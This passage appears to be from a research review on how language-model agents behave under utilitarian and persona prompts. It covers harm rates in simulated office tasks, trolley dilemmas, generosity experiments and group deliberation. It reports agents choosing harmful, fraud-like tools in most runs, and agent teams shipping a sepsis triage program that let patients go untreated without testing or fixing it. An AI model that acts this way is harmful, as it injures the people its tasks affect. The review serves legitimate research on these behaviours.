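In one study's simulated office tasks, low harm rates came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, and less from refusals. Wang and colleagues' agents sometimes stalled too. In runs that went beyond the sixth turn, they mostly kept using a harmless tool that settled nothing. If an agent reaches a decision in 75 percent of runs and chooses harm in 94 percent of those, its harm rate is 0.75 × 0.94, or about 70 percent. A prompt that made it decide every time would raise the rate to 94 percent, even if its preference for harm stayed the same.

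### Resistance to harmful roles

Other research suggests that models are bad at playing people who tolerate harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the backgrounds of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Their win rate measures how often the model's answer is kinder or more cautious than the person's, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference from people. On questions about harm, the average win rate across 18 models was 0.569, and 17 of the 18 were more averse to harm than people.

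The researchers then rewrote the personas for three models to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm, but none of the models became less averse to harm than the human respondents. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training has reduced models' ability to imitate less kind people.

A model that gives cautious answers about harm in a survey can apparently still choose the harmful tool when its goal requires it, so this caution may not stop a utilitarian prompt from producing a harmful agent. Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, ended 88.7 percent of its runs in harm in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, which included no ethical instruction.

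At least one model can play a callous person, though others can't. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a prompt describing a Machiavellian character, one who manipulates and exploits others. Its callousness score on a questionnaire rose from 1.77 to 5.00, the maximum.

The same model's answers about sacrificing people were much harder to change. Berg and Lulla also steered it by strengthening internal features linked to manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. In five dilemmas with a trolley-like trade-off, including killing someone to prevent future crimes and swerving a vehicle into pedestrians, its willingness stayed at 1 or 2 out of 5. In three others, it switched from refusal to acceptance. These involved exploiting a child for the family's gain, smothering a baby to avoid being caught, and concealing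 a sexually transmitted infection from a partner. According to Berg and Lulla, the harm in these three directly benefits the person who does it.

Llama thus resisted harm for the greater good more strongly than harm for personal advantage, which is nearly the reverse of what a utilitarian would want. The result also fits *CORDA*, where most models refused to push someone off the footbridge despite their instructions. Safety training seems to protect best against the sacrifices in well-known moral dilemmas, while the harms in Wang and colleagues' scenarios look more like office fraud.

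### Trolley answers that depend on the question

Researchers need to know how much trolley answers vary without a utilitarian prompt before they attribute a change to one. Himmelreich provides the best measure of this variation in a replication, using data from March 2026, of a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. The original question named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no along with the number of deaths. Himmelreich put this question and the matching footbridge question to each of four OpenAI models 1,000 times. He then tried several other wordings 100 times each, including one that described the case in full and another that asked whether the act was morally permissible.

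The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of the sacrifice in the second experiment.

| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Trolley, permissible? | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
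| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever rose by 86 points when the question described the case. This was three times the rise Wang and colleagues found with their utilitarian instruction, though it involved no moral theory. Refusals account for much of the variation. On the original footbridge question, o3-mini declined to answer 86 percent of the time and o3 55 percent. When asked about permissibility, o3-mini never refused and split almost evenly between yes and no.

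Some models that seemed utilitarian were probably just answering yes regardless of the question. When Himmelreich reversed the trolley question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91 percent of the time, so its perfect score on the original question is weak evidence of its moral views. The two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, never answered yes to the reversed question.

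Answers also changed over time. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30.3 percent of the first 1,000 answers and in 14 percent nine days later, though the model version and question were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. If an experimenter ran the neutral prompt one week and the utilitarian prompt the next, they could mistake such a change for an effect of the utilitarian prompt, so experimenters should alternate the prompts within one session.

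These OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that newer models still disagreed about whether to push in the footbridge dilemma and about which moral theory supported their answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, judged pushing impermissible because it uses a person as a mere means. None of these newer models had a utilitarian persona. There appear to be no tests of such personas on sacrificial dilemmas with the strongest models of 2026.

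### Training a model on utilitarian decisions

Training can change a model's choices more thoroughly than a prompt can, but the model learns whatever version of utilitarianism the training data contain. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 dilemmas, rewarding it for choosing the action labelled utilitarian and, by a smaller amount, for using utilitarian vocabulary. They then tested it on 50 new dilemmas with a prompt that mentioned no moral theory.

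The alignment score measures how well the model's choices match utilitarianism compared with deontology and virtue ethics. It rose from 0.207 to a peak of 0.964. The three theories' scores always add up to 1, and the formula can magnify the differences between them, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that 96.4 percent of the choices were utilitarian. But the increase does show that the model had learned something it could apply to new cases without a reminder.

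The model may have learned a caricature of utilitarianism. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the labels by reasoning as a utilitarian about each dilemma. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the only options are to kill the soldier or refuse. Claude labeled killing as the utilitarian choice. A careful utilitarian would consider what happens when armies kill the wounded. The other side may do the same, and soldiers who expect to die anyway have less reason to surrender. The label may still be right on some assumptions, but the scenario doesn't include them.

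An and Du also kept only dilemmas on which the three theories disagreed. This removed every harm that all three would reject, and those are the cases in which a utilitarian must refrain from harm. A model that had only learned to choose the harsher option could do well on the test whenever that option was labeled utilitarian.

### More harm and more useless harm

Over-enactment means that a prompt makes an agent choose more harm that does no good, not just more harm overall. Berg and Lulla distinguish the two by using two kinds of dilemma, as in process dissociation. In ten dilemmas, the harm could lead to a much better outcome, and in another ten it has little benefit. The last two columns give sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), explained earlier.

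| Condition | Useful harms accepted | Useless harms accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona or steering | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Machiavellian prompt | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Steering towards antisocial traits | 50% | 48% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Steering away from antisocial traits | 36% | 40% | −0.11 | 0.31 |

The Machiavellian prompt mostly made the model more willing to harm and barely improved its ability to tell when harm helps. The model's acceptance of useful harms rose from 20 to 50 percent, which on its own would suggest that it had become more utilitarian, but its acceptance of useless harms doubled. The remaining gap of ten points between the two amounts to a single dilemma, since there were ten of each kind.

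The last row shows that the model accepted more harm of both kinds when steered away from antisocial traits than when unsteered, even though this steering should have made it gentler. Interfering with a model in any direction may raise its acceptance of harm, which is one more reason to use the control prompts described earlier.

Berg and Lulla's character was a manipulator, so their results don't show the effect of a utilitarian prompt. Wang and colleagues used a utilitarian instruction, but their scenarios contain few harms, if any, that a utilitarian should choose. Their agent might have approved every harm, or it might have distinguished useful harms from useless ones but set its threshold for approving them too low. The standard trolley and footbridge cases lack harms that a utilitarian should reject, because the sacrifice always saves more people than it kills.

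Varying the numbers would help fill both gaps. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes how many lives each sacrifice saves and measures how steeply a model's willingness to act rises with the benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to the number of lives saved, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, barely responded. But a perfect act utilitarian would approve every sacrifice that saves more lives than it takes, other things being equal, so its willingness would be equally high for two lives saved and for twenty. An agent that approved every sacrifice would give the same answers, and would differ only in cases such as killing two people to save one.

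## Impartial concern under utilitarian prompts

Experiments on utilitarian prompts have mostly measured harm, so most of the evidence about whether agents help strangers comes from generosity studies that used other instructions. In several of those studies, the most generous choice isn't the utilitarian one.

### Ten units and a stranger

Suppose an agent holds 10 units of some resource. Each unit it keeps adds 1 to its own welfare, and each unit it gives away adds 3 to a stranger's. If it gives g units, total welfare is

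3g + (10 − g) = 10 + 2g

| Units given | Agent's welfare | Stranger's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A utilitarian gives away all the units, because splitting them evenly produces only 20 and the split that leaves both parties equally well off produces only 15.

The agent should keep giving for as long as the next unit does more good for someone else than for the agent. If the stranger needs only four units and gets 0.5 from each further one, the agent should give four and keep six, for a total of 18, compared with 15 from giving all ten. If the stranger gets only 0.25 from every unit, the agent should keep them all.

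Under utilitarianism, closeness doesn't count in itself. If a friend would gain 2 points of wellbeing from each unit of a resource and a stranger would gain 3, the stranger should get the resource. The agent's user also counts no more than anyone else. Closeness can still matter indirectly, for instance when the agent knows a friend's needs better than a stranger's.

### Four meanings of impartial concern

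Researchers who call a model altruistic or prosocial may be measuring any of four things:

| What the study measures | In the ten-unit example | How an agent could have it without being utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with impartial statements | It agrees that strangers matter as much as friends | It agrees, then keeps all ten units |
| Generosity | It gives units away | It gives even when each unit is worth only 0.25 to the stranger |
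| Impartiality between recipients | It divides someone else's units by the good they do | It gives up nothing of its own |
| Giving up its own goal | It gives away units that its task needs | It abandons its task for anyone who asks |

The Oxford scale measures only agreement with moral statements, so the high beneficence scores of many unprompted models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* are weak evidence of how much they would give.

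Generosity can conflict with utilitarianism. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses altruism prompts that tell a model to emphasize "putting others' needs first" and to recommend what benefits other people, regardless of the loss to the person acting. A utilitarian counts that loss in full. If an agent had ten units, each worth 1 to itself and 0.25 to a stranger, following these prompts might lead it to give away all ten, which would reduce total welfare from 10 to 2.5.

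### What an artificial agent can lose

A model has no money of its own, so researchers have to specify what it would lose by donating. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, gave each agent a human persona with an income and a level of altruism. In a sample answer from the paper's 2025 version, a GPT-4o agent hesitated to donate because its income was "already limited". Because that income existed only in the prompt, the answer shows how the model portrays a person short of money, not what the model itself would give up.

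The agent's assigned task is a better basis for testing sacrifice, because the agent can really fail at it. But the user usually bears the loss, and models may be more partial to their users than to themselves. *Social Priors* (2026) reports 2,272 choices between tasks that helped different beneficiaries. Before further training, the original model's fitted preference for helping the user was 1.57 higher than for helping a third party and 2.82 higher than for benefiting itself. A gap of x means that the model picks the preferred task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) when the tasks are otherwise alike, so it would help the user over a third party about 83 percent of the time and a third party over itself about 78 percent of the time. A test that requires a model to put strangers before itself may be much easier to pass than one that requires it to put strangers before its user.

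Developers want agents to be loyal to their users. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) holds that an agent negotiating for someone must stay on that person's side when the other party pressures or flatters it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a legal duty of loyalty under which all the benefits of an agent's actions go to the person it acts for. Both requirements conflict with an instruction to give the user's interests the same weight as everyone else's. An agent that won't give its user's money to strangers may be respecting the user's claim to the money. It may even have a utilitarian reason to refuse, since people would stop trusting agents with money if agents gave it away.

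Impartiality might be easier for a model than for a person in one respect. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a language model has no class or racial identity of its own to suppress, because it has no single human biography, although its training data still give it a cultural location. But *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini showed more regard for the welfare of models from their own family than for that of other models.

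### Dictator games

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. If a dollar is worth the same to both, every division produces the same total welfare, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one over another. The basic game therefore measures generosity. To test impartial beneficence, researchers have to change what a transfer is worth or who receives it.

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 trials with each of ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each agent had a random human persona with details such as age, income, occupation and personality type. The agent and the recipient started with equal sums, and the agent then received extra money that it could share. In some trials it could also take money from the recipient. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the agent would meet afterwards.

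Most models usually gave either nothing or half. In human experiments, about 36 percent of people give nothing, 17 percent give half and 5 percent give everything. If money is worth more to whoever has less, a utilitarian would give half in Ma's game, because the players started out equally well off. An agent that follows a norm of equal sharing would also give half.

Six of the ten models gave significantly more to friends than to strangers, and eight gave more to strangers they would meet afterwards. A utilitarian would treat all these recipients alike unless the relationship changed the consequences. The two models that showed neither effect made so many arithmetic errors that only 773 and 535 of their 10,000 trials were logically correct, so a real preference could easily have gone undetected. Ma's personas contained no moral theory, and an accurate portrayal of most people would include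 some favouritism towards friends.

Even a prompt that asks for generosity may produce only equal sharing. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, a small Llama model gave away an average of 46.4 percent of its money with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent as a "selfish" one. People give about 28 percent on average, according to *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which also warns that models' answers can depend on exact wording and even punctuation. In the ten-unit example, an agent that gave away only half would lose a third of the possible welfare.

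The researchers also steered the Llama model's activations towards generosity, and report that this increased giving in dictator games that multiplied each transferred dollar by 4 or by 0.25. A utilitarian would give more when a dollar becomes four, but nothing when it becomes 25 cents, unless the recipient needed the money far more. The steering seems to have made the model more generous without making it more sensitive to how much good its gifts did.

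### Donations, intentions and punishment

An early experiment shows that a moral prompt can affect donations unpredictably. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-3 to donate to the international charity Save the Children. They ran the conversation 20 times per prompt. If the model agreed to give, it chose from five amounts between $10 and $250.

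| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $144.87 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112.45 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108.07 |
| No moral prompt | $92.66 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." | $88.09 |
| "You are politically conservative." | $23.93 |

The prompt that denied that people matter equally produced a slightly larger average donation than the prompt about equity, though the margins of error overlap. The largest donations came from a prompt about loyalty to one's country. The size of a donation, which cost the model nothing, was therefore a poor guide to impartiality.

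The conservative prompt may have made the model imitate an exaggerated version of conservatism, which Abdulhai and colleagues suggest it learned from its training data. With that prompt, the model usually refused to donate, although they cite evidence that American conservatives give more than liberals. The prompt also made the model's answers to a questionnaire about moral values less like those of real conservatives than its answers without a prompt. The word "utilitarian" could have a similar effect, but they didn't test it.

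Zhou and colleagues compared 104 agents with 104 people in six situations, including donating, volunteering and recycling. Both groups stated how willing they were to help on a seven-point scale, without actually giving anything up. People averaged 4.23, and the averages for the five models ranged from 3.76 for LLaMA-3-8B to 4.88 for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also measured how unequal policies changed these ratings for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. Ratings fell by 25 to 32 percent when only some agents received recognition or benefits for the same help, and by 19 to 23 percent when helping was more burdensome for some than for others. A heavier burden can be a utilitarian reason to help less, but missing out on recognition is a much weaker reason because the people who need help would gain just as much.

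Another of their tasks shows that an agent can give up money for moral reasons and still lower total welfare. The agent watched one player divide $30 with another. It could then accept the division and collect $10, or spend part of that $10 to wipe out the divider's share. Suppose the divider keeps $25 and offers $5, and punishment costs $2. The three players have $40 in total if the agent accepts, but only $13 if it punishes. The players changed with every trial, so punishment was unlikely to deter anyone, and a utilitarian would normally accept. The GPT models punished very unfair divisions more often than people did.

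### A city of 225 agents

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) tests agents in a setting where an agent's own welfare directly conflicts with the total welfare of all agents. The study placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each and let them move. An agent's satisfaction depends on r, the share of its block's places that are occupied. Satisfaction is 2r when the block is at most half full and 1.5 − r when it is fuller, so all agents are most satisfied when each block holds 25.

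For example, an agent in a block of 20 has a satisfaction of 0.80. If it moves to a block of 30, its satisfaction rises to 0.88. The 19 agents it leaves drop from 0.80 to 0.76, and the 30 it joins drop from 0.90 to 0.88. The agent gains 0.08, but the others lose a total of 1.36 (19 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.02), so a utilitarian would stay, other things being equal.

The researchers told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and total satisfaction, and let them decide how to weigh the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently favoured total satisfaction, even when this reduced their own. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default, as did Qwen2.5-7B, but these models acted for the group more often once they could use a shared message board. Putting themselves first did not violate the instruction, which did not require them to count everyone equally.

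### Dividing other people's resources

Models often look more utilitarian when they have nothing at stake. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one example, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving each good to whoever values it most produces a total value of 45 + 40 + 35 = 120. Giving each person exactly 35 leaves one good unused and produces a total of only 70. Overall, people often chose equality, while the models mostly favoured efficient divisions.

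This preference depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4o chose from a list of divisions instead of devising its own, it picked the equal division more than 60 percent of the time. When a model was itself a recipient, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) similarly found that many models favoured efficiency when they distributed work among other agents, but that simple threats or temptations moved them towards fairer outcomes.

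Naming a principle didn't ensure that models followed it. Hosseini and Khanna prompted models to care about minimizing inequality, but even GPT-4o, the most responsive, chose the most equal division only about 17 percent of the time. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided $10,000 among requests for aid. The median gap in aid between requests with structural causes and requests where people had caused their own hardship was $165 under the basic wording, $280 when the prompt named need as the criterion, and $381 when it named merit. Fault may affect merit, but it doesn't change how much people need. A utilitarian would consider fault only if it affected how much good the money would do.

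### The missing direct tests

None of these experiments on giving, helping and dividing resources used a prompt that named utilitarianism or told the agent to count everyone's welfare equally. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. Its agents chose between ways of dividing payoffs with another player, such as 400 points each or 375 for the agent and 750 for the other player. Agents told to care about efficiency chose the larger total, those told to care only about equity chose equal payoffs, and self-interested agents took the most for themselves. Without an instruction, some models chose efficiently and others selfishly.

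A short instruction can therefore make an agent maximize a total when it can see the payoffs. But the efficiency instruction nearly states the answer, and the points can't be exchanged for anything. Manning and Horton (2025) explain in *General Social Agents* why success in one game isn't enough. An agent told to offer between $6 and $9 might match people's behaviour perfectly in a $20 game, but the instruction makes no sense in a $5 game. For a utilitarian agent, the second test would be cases where helping is wasteful.

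There appear to be no published tests in which an agent prompted to be utilitarian chooses between its user and strangers, near and distant recipients, or effective and ineffective charities. Whether such agents neglect beneficence is therefore less well tested than whether they do too much harm, though the lack of tests is not evidence that they neglect it. Results without a utilitarian prompt are mixed. Ma's agents often favoured friends, but *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that closeness changed many models' judgments less than it changed people's. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied closeness and the severity of the wrongdoing, and found that models' own decisions were closer to what they judged right than to what they predicted people would do.

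A direct test of impartial concern could have the agent divide the same ten units between its user's project and a clinic for strangers, between a nearby town and a distant one, or between a charity that produces 3 units of welfare per unit given and one that produces 1.5. The first two choices also need versions in which the user or the nearby town would gain more, to detect an agent that always favors strangers or the distant town. In the charity choice, the more effective charity should sometimes be the less familiar one.

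The choice between the user and strangers needs another version in which the user permits the agent to help strangers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that explicit orders constrain models even when the stakes are high, so permission could make a large difference. If the agent gives to strangers only when it has permission, loyalty to the user explains its earlier refusal better than indifference to strangers does. If it still keeps everything for the user, indifference becomes the more likely explanation.

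## What group discussion does to the two dimensions

Agents with no moral instruction become more accepting of some sacrifices when they discuss them with each other. So if three agents with a utilitarian prompt discuss the footbridge case and approve of the push more than a single unprompted model does, some or all of the difference may come from the discussion rather than the prompt.

### Six models, alone and in groups

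The main evidence comes from *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, in which Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025. Each agent's system prompt contained only a name. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument, and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three agents discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each agent then privately wrote an argument and gave a rating.

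Some dilemmas were personal, meaning that someone harms the victim directly, and others were impersonal. In one pair, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the personal version the doctor can poison the patient, and in the impersonal version the doctor can press a hospital override that ends the patient's life. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in groups.

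| Dilemmas | All groups | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Impersonal | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

These estimates are on a logit scale, so an estimate of b multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by e^b. For personal dilemmas the multiplier is e^0.64, or about 1.9, so a model that rated 30 percent of sacrifices at 5 or higher when alone would do so for about 45 percent in a group. None of the impersonal estimates differs significantly from zero. All six models shifted on personal dilemmas, with estimates ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma3. GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or more.

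The regression has no term identifying which agents shared a discussion. Two agents who persuaded each other to answer 6 may therefore count as two independent pieces of evidence, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The estimate for the personal effect is 14 times its standard error, so it would probably survive a correction, but some of the smaller effects might not.

One discussion that the researchers print in full suggests how ratings can climb. In its dilemma, an enemy doctor will perform lethal experiments on one of a parent's two children if the parent hands that child over, and on both if the parent refuses. The first agent rated handing over a child at 2. The ratings then rose to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the first agent's private rating afterwards was 7. The number of lives at stake never changed, and the first agent had already said in its first turn that the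 choice might save one child. The later turns mostly added compliments and appeals to empathy and "moral resilience", and each agent cited the other's higher rating when it raised its own.

### The conflict over impartial beneficence

The researchers also gave the Oxford scale to solo agents and groups. A table in their preprint gives the difference between the two conditions for each model, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

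| Model | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 3.35* | −0.27 |
| QwQ | 2.61* | −0.77* |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.67* | −1.15* |
| Llama3.3 | 1.63* | −5.36* |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.43* | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 | −0.43 | 0.12 |

If positive numbers mean higher agreement in groups, discussion pushed most of these models towards the caricature. Gemma3's odds of agreeing more strongly with the harm items rose about 28-fold, with no clear change in beneficence. Qwen2.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. QwQ and GPT-4.1 accepted more harm and became less impartial. Llama3.3's fall on beneficence was large enough that a model rating 90 percent of those items at 5 or higher when alone would do so for about 4 percent in a group. Only Qwen3 showed no significant change on either subscale.

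The preprint's text contradicts this reading. It reports a significant rise in impartial beneficence across all the models together, with a p-value but no estimate, and the abstract lists "enhanced impartiality" among the causes of the shift. But the table shows no significant rise for any model, and it is hard to see how pooling five falls and one tiny rise could produce a significant rise overall.

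A reversed sign could explain the conflict. The appendix codes solo answers as 0 and group answers as 1, so a positive estimate means a rise in groups. But the researchers don't follow this convention throughout. For a different set of dilemmas, they describe negative estimates for QwQ (−0.363) and Llama3.3 (−0.868) and a positive estimate for GPT-4.1 (+0.427) all as shifts towards utilitarianism.

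If only the beneficence column has its signs reversed, most models rose on both subscales and so became more utilitarian overall. If both columns have their signs reversed, the groups became more impartial and less willing to harm, which fits badly with the personal dilemmas, where the same models became more accepting of direct harm. The researchers' later poster describes GPT-4.1 as more "beneficence-oriented" in groups, which agrees with the preprint's text but not its table.

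The evidence supports no firm conclusion about how discussion affects impartial beneficence. A rise in endorsement of instrumental harm is more plausible, because the results on the personal dilemmas also suggest one, but the Oxford scale has only four harm items. The researchers also asked people to rate how utilitarian a sample of the models' arguments were. Those ratings correlated with the models' own scores at 0.58 overall and at −0.39 for instrumental harm. The harm correlation is based on only six arguments, so it is too imprecise to either support or undermine the scores.

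Qwen3 had the second-largest shift on personal dilemmas (1.23) but no significant change on either subscale. Something other than the traits those subscales measure must have raised its ratings, perhaps a greater readiness to endorse action, which the poster reports for both Qwen3 and QwQ.

### Why human groups shift

Keshmirian had earlier studied the same effect in people. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) found that groups reached more utilitarian judgments by consensus than individuals did alone. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2021), discussion did not change people's individual judgments, and they consented to a group verdict they did not necessarily share. They were also less stressed after responding to the dilemmas, so being in a group may have made it easier to endorse something upsetting.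 In the language models, by contrast, private ratings changed too.

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used the CNI model described earlier to look for the cause. Human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but equally sensitive to norms and equally reluctant to act.

Paying more attention to consequences should raise a group's sensitivity (d'), while caring less about norms would only lower its criterion (c). The human result therefore looks like an improvement by utilitarian standards.

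The language models did not share a pattern of this kind. On the CNI dilemmas, Gemma3 groups became more utilitarian only when the action stayed within moral norms, while Llama3.3 groups favoured the greater overall good even when this broke those norms. The preprint had also described Llama3.3 groups as more accepting of decisions with the worst outcomes, which would be over-enactment.

Not all the human evidence shows a utilitarian shift. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again, rating how acceptable and how morally required each option was. Groups rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option as more acceptable and less required than individuals had, as though settling on whatever nobody strongly opposed. Groups also moved towards the majority's view, and people's later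 individual judgments changed.

Germar's result suggests that greater tolerance of every option could also explain the language models' higher ratings. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues asked only how acceptable the sacrifice was, so a more tolerant agent would give a higher rating even without accepting act utilitarianism, which holds that the better option is required and the alternative wrong. The printed discussion fits this explanation well, because it appeals to empathy over strict judgment. The lack of a shift on impersonal dilemmas fits less well, because general tolerance should have raised those ratings too. Asking groups to rate how acceptable each option is, and whether it is required, would help test this explanation.

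### Shared responsibility in working teams

Groups of agents can also do harm because each member leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two incompatible goals: to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

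No agent was given a moral theory, but a utilitarian would have strongly favored treatment. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating everybody would cost $350,000 more than treating nobody, or $12,500 for each life saved if treatment always worked.

With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix it, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. In a regression across the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but by only 4 after controlling for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles.

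The coders in the basic team could not talk to one another, so dividing the work was enough to cause this gap. Adding a group chat raised the sepsis score by about 12 points on average, though the increase was not statistically significant. Discussion and shared responsibility are therefore separate influences, and an experiment that compares one agent with a team may mix their effects.

A utilitarian team that let patients die to save money would seem to neglect beneficence, even if each member would have helped them when acting alone. One way to check whether it does is to put one agent in charge. When Srinivasan and colleagues made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the manager write a safety document, the team scored 32 points higher than the basic team. If a similar change made utilitarian agents help strangers, their earlier failure would have had more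 to do with the team's structure than with their understanding of utilitarianism.

### Groups with more than one moral theory

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues also told some agents to reason as utilitarians and others as deontologists. Pairs of deontologists moved towards utilitarian judgments between the first round and the joint verdict (0.377), while pairs with one agent of each kind moved away from them (−0.323). If the second figure averages both members, the utilitarian must have moved further towards the deontologist's position than the deontologist moved towards the utilitarian's. The researchers suggest mixing moral frameworks to undo the utilitarian shift. They report no result for pairs of utilitarians, which would show whether discussion strengthens the effects of a utilitarian prompt.

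Mixing models without assigning them theories had less predictable effects. Pairs of different models moved away from utilitarian judgments (−0.30), while pairs of the same model moved towards them (0.29). Pairs of models of different sizes moved much further towards them (1.40).

Members of larger panels influence one another in a similar way. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced a system in which personas with different ethical frameworks or professional roles debate medical dilemmas. A post by the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes two such debates about allocating ventilators. In the first, the consequentialist and an intensive-care nurse voted to allow doctors to withdraw a ventilator from one patient for the sake of another, while four other personas preferred a lottery to break ties. The second panel included a legal adviser, and the nurse switched to the lottery after hearing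 about the legal risks of withdrawal. Each panel voted only once, so we can't tell how often this happens, but the switch shows that a persona's verdict may depend on the panel's other members.

### Separating the prompt from the discussion

An experiment can separate these influences by running each prompt both alone and in groups. With a neutral and a utilitarian prompt there are four conditions, and the model for the ratings is

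log-odds of a higher rating = a + p × (utilitarian prompt) + g × (group) + i × (utilitarian prompt × group)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline, a, is for a solo agent with the neutral prompt, p is the effect of the utilitarian prompt on a solo agent, g is the effect of discussion on agents with the neutral prompt, and i, the interaction, is the extra effect of combining the two. The difference between a utilitarian group and a neutral solo agent is p + g + i, which could be large even if p were zero.

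The interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose discussion raises approval of sacrifices from 30 to 46 percent with the neutral prompt and from 90 to 95 percent with the utilitarian one. In percentage points, discussion seems to affect the utilitarian agents much less (5 against 16), but that is because their approval had little room to rise. Discussion roughly doubles the odds of approval with both prompts, so i is about zero.

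The interaction could plausibly go in either direction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that deliberation mostly strengthened the initial leanings of agents with assigned personas. Those agents were not discussing moral dilemmas, but if utilitarian agents behave the same way, discussion should make them more extreme. Utilitarian agents might instead correct one another's mistakes, such as overlooking a side effect. Testing them on harms that lower total welfare would distinguish these outcomes, because agents who correct one another should approve fewer of these harms after discussion. Researchers should estimate the interaction separately for help cases, since discussion could make agents more willing to sacrifice people without making them more generous.

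The form of the discussion has to stay the same across prompts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the turn-taking protocol affects how readily models conform to one another. Solo agents should also get as much time to think as groups do. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues included such a control, in which a single model repeatedly criticized and revised its own reasoning.

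## What utilitarianism recommends when other agents respond

Comparing total welfare with and without an act gives a definite answer only if we know what everyone else will do. The same act can be the best or the worst available, depending on what other agents choose, and their choices may depend on what they expect the agent to do. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* makes the stronger claim that the principle of utility alone gives a person no useful guidance without some knowledge of how others are likely to act.

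### Two buttons

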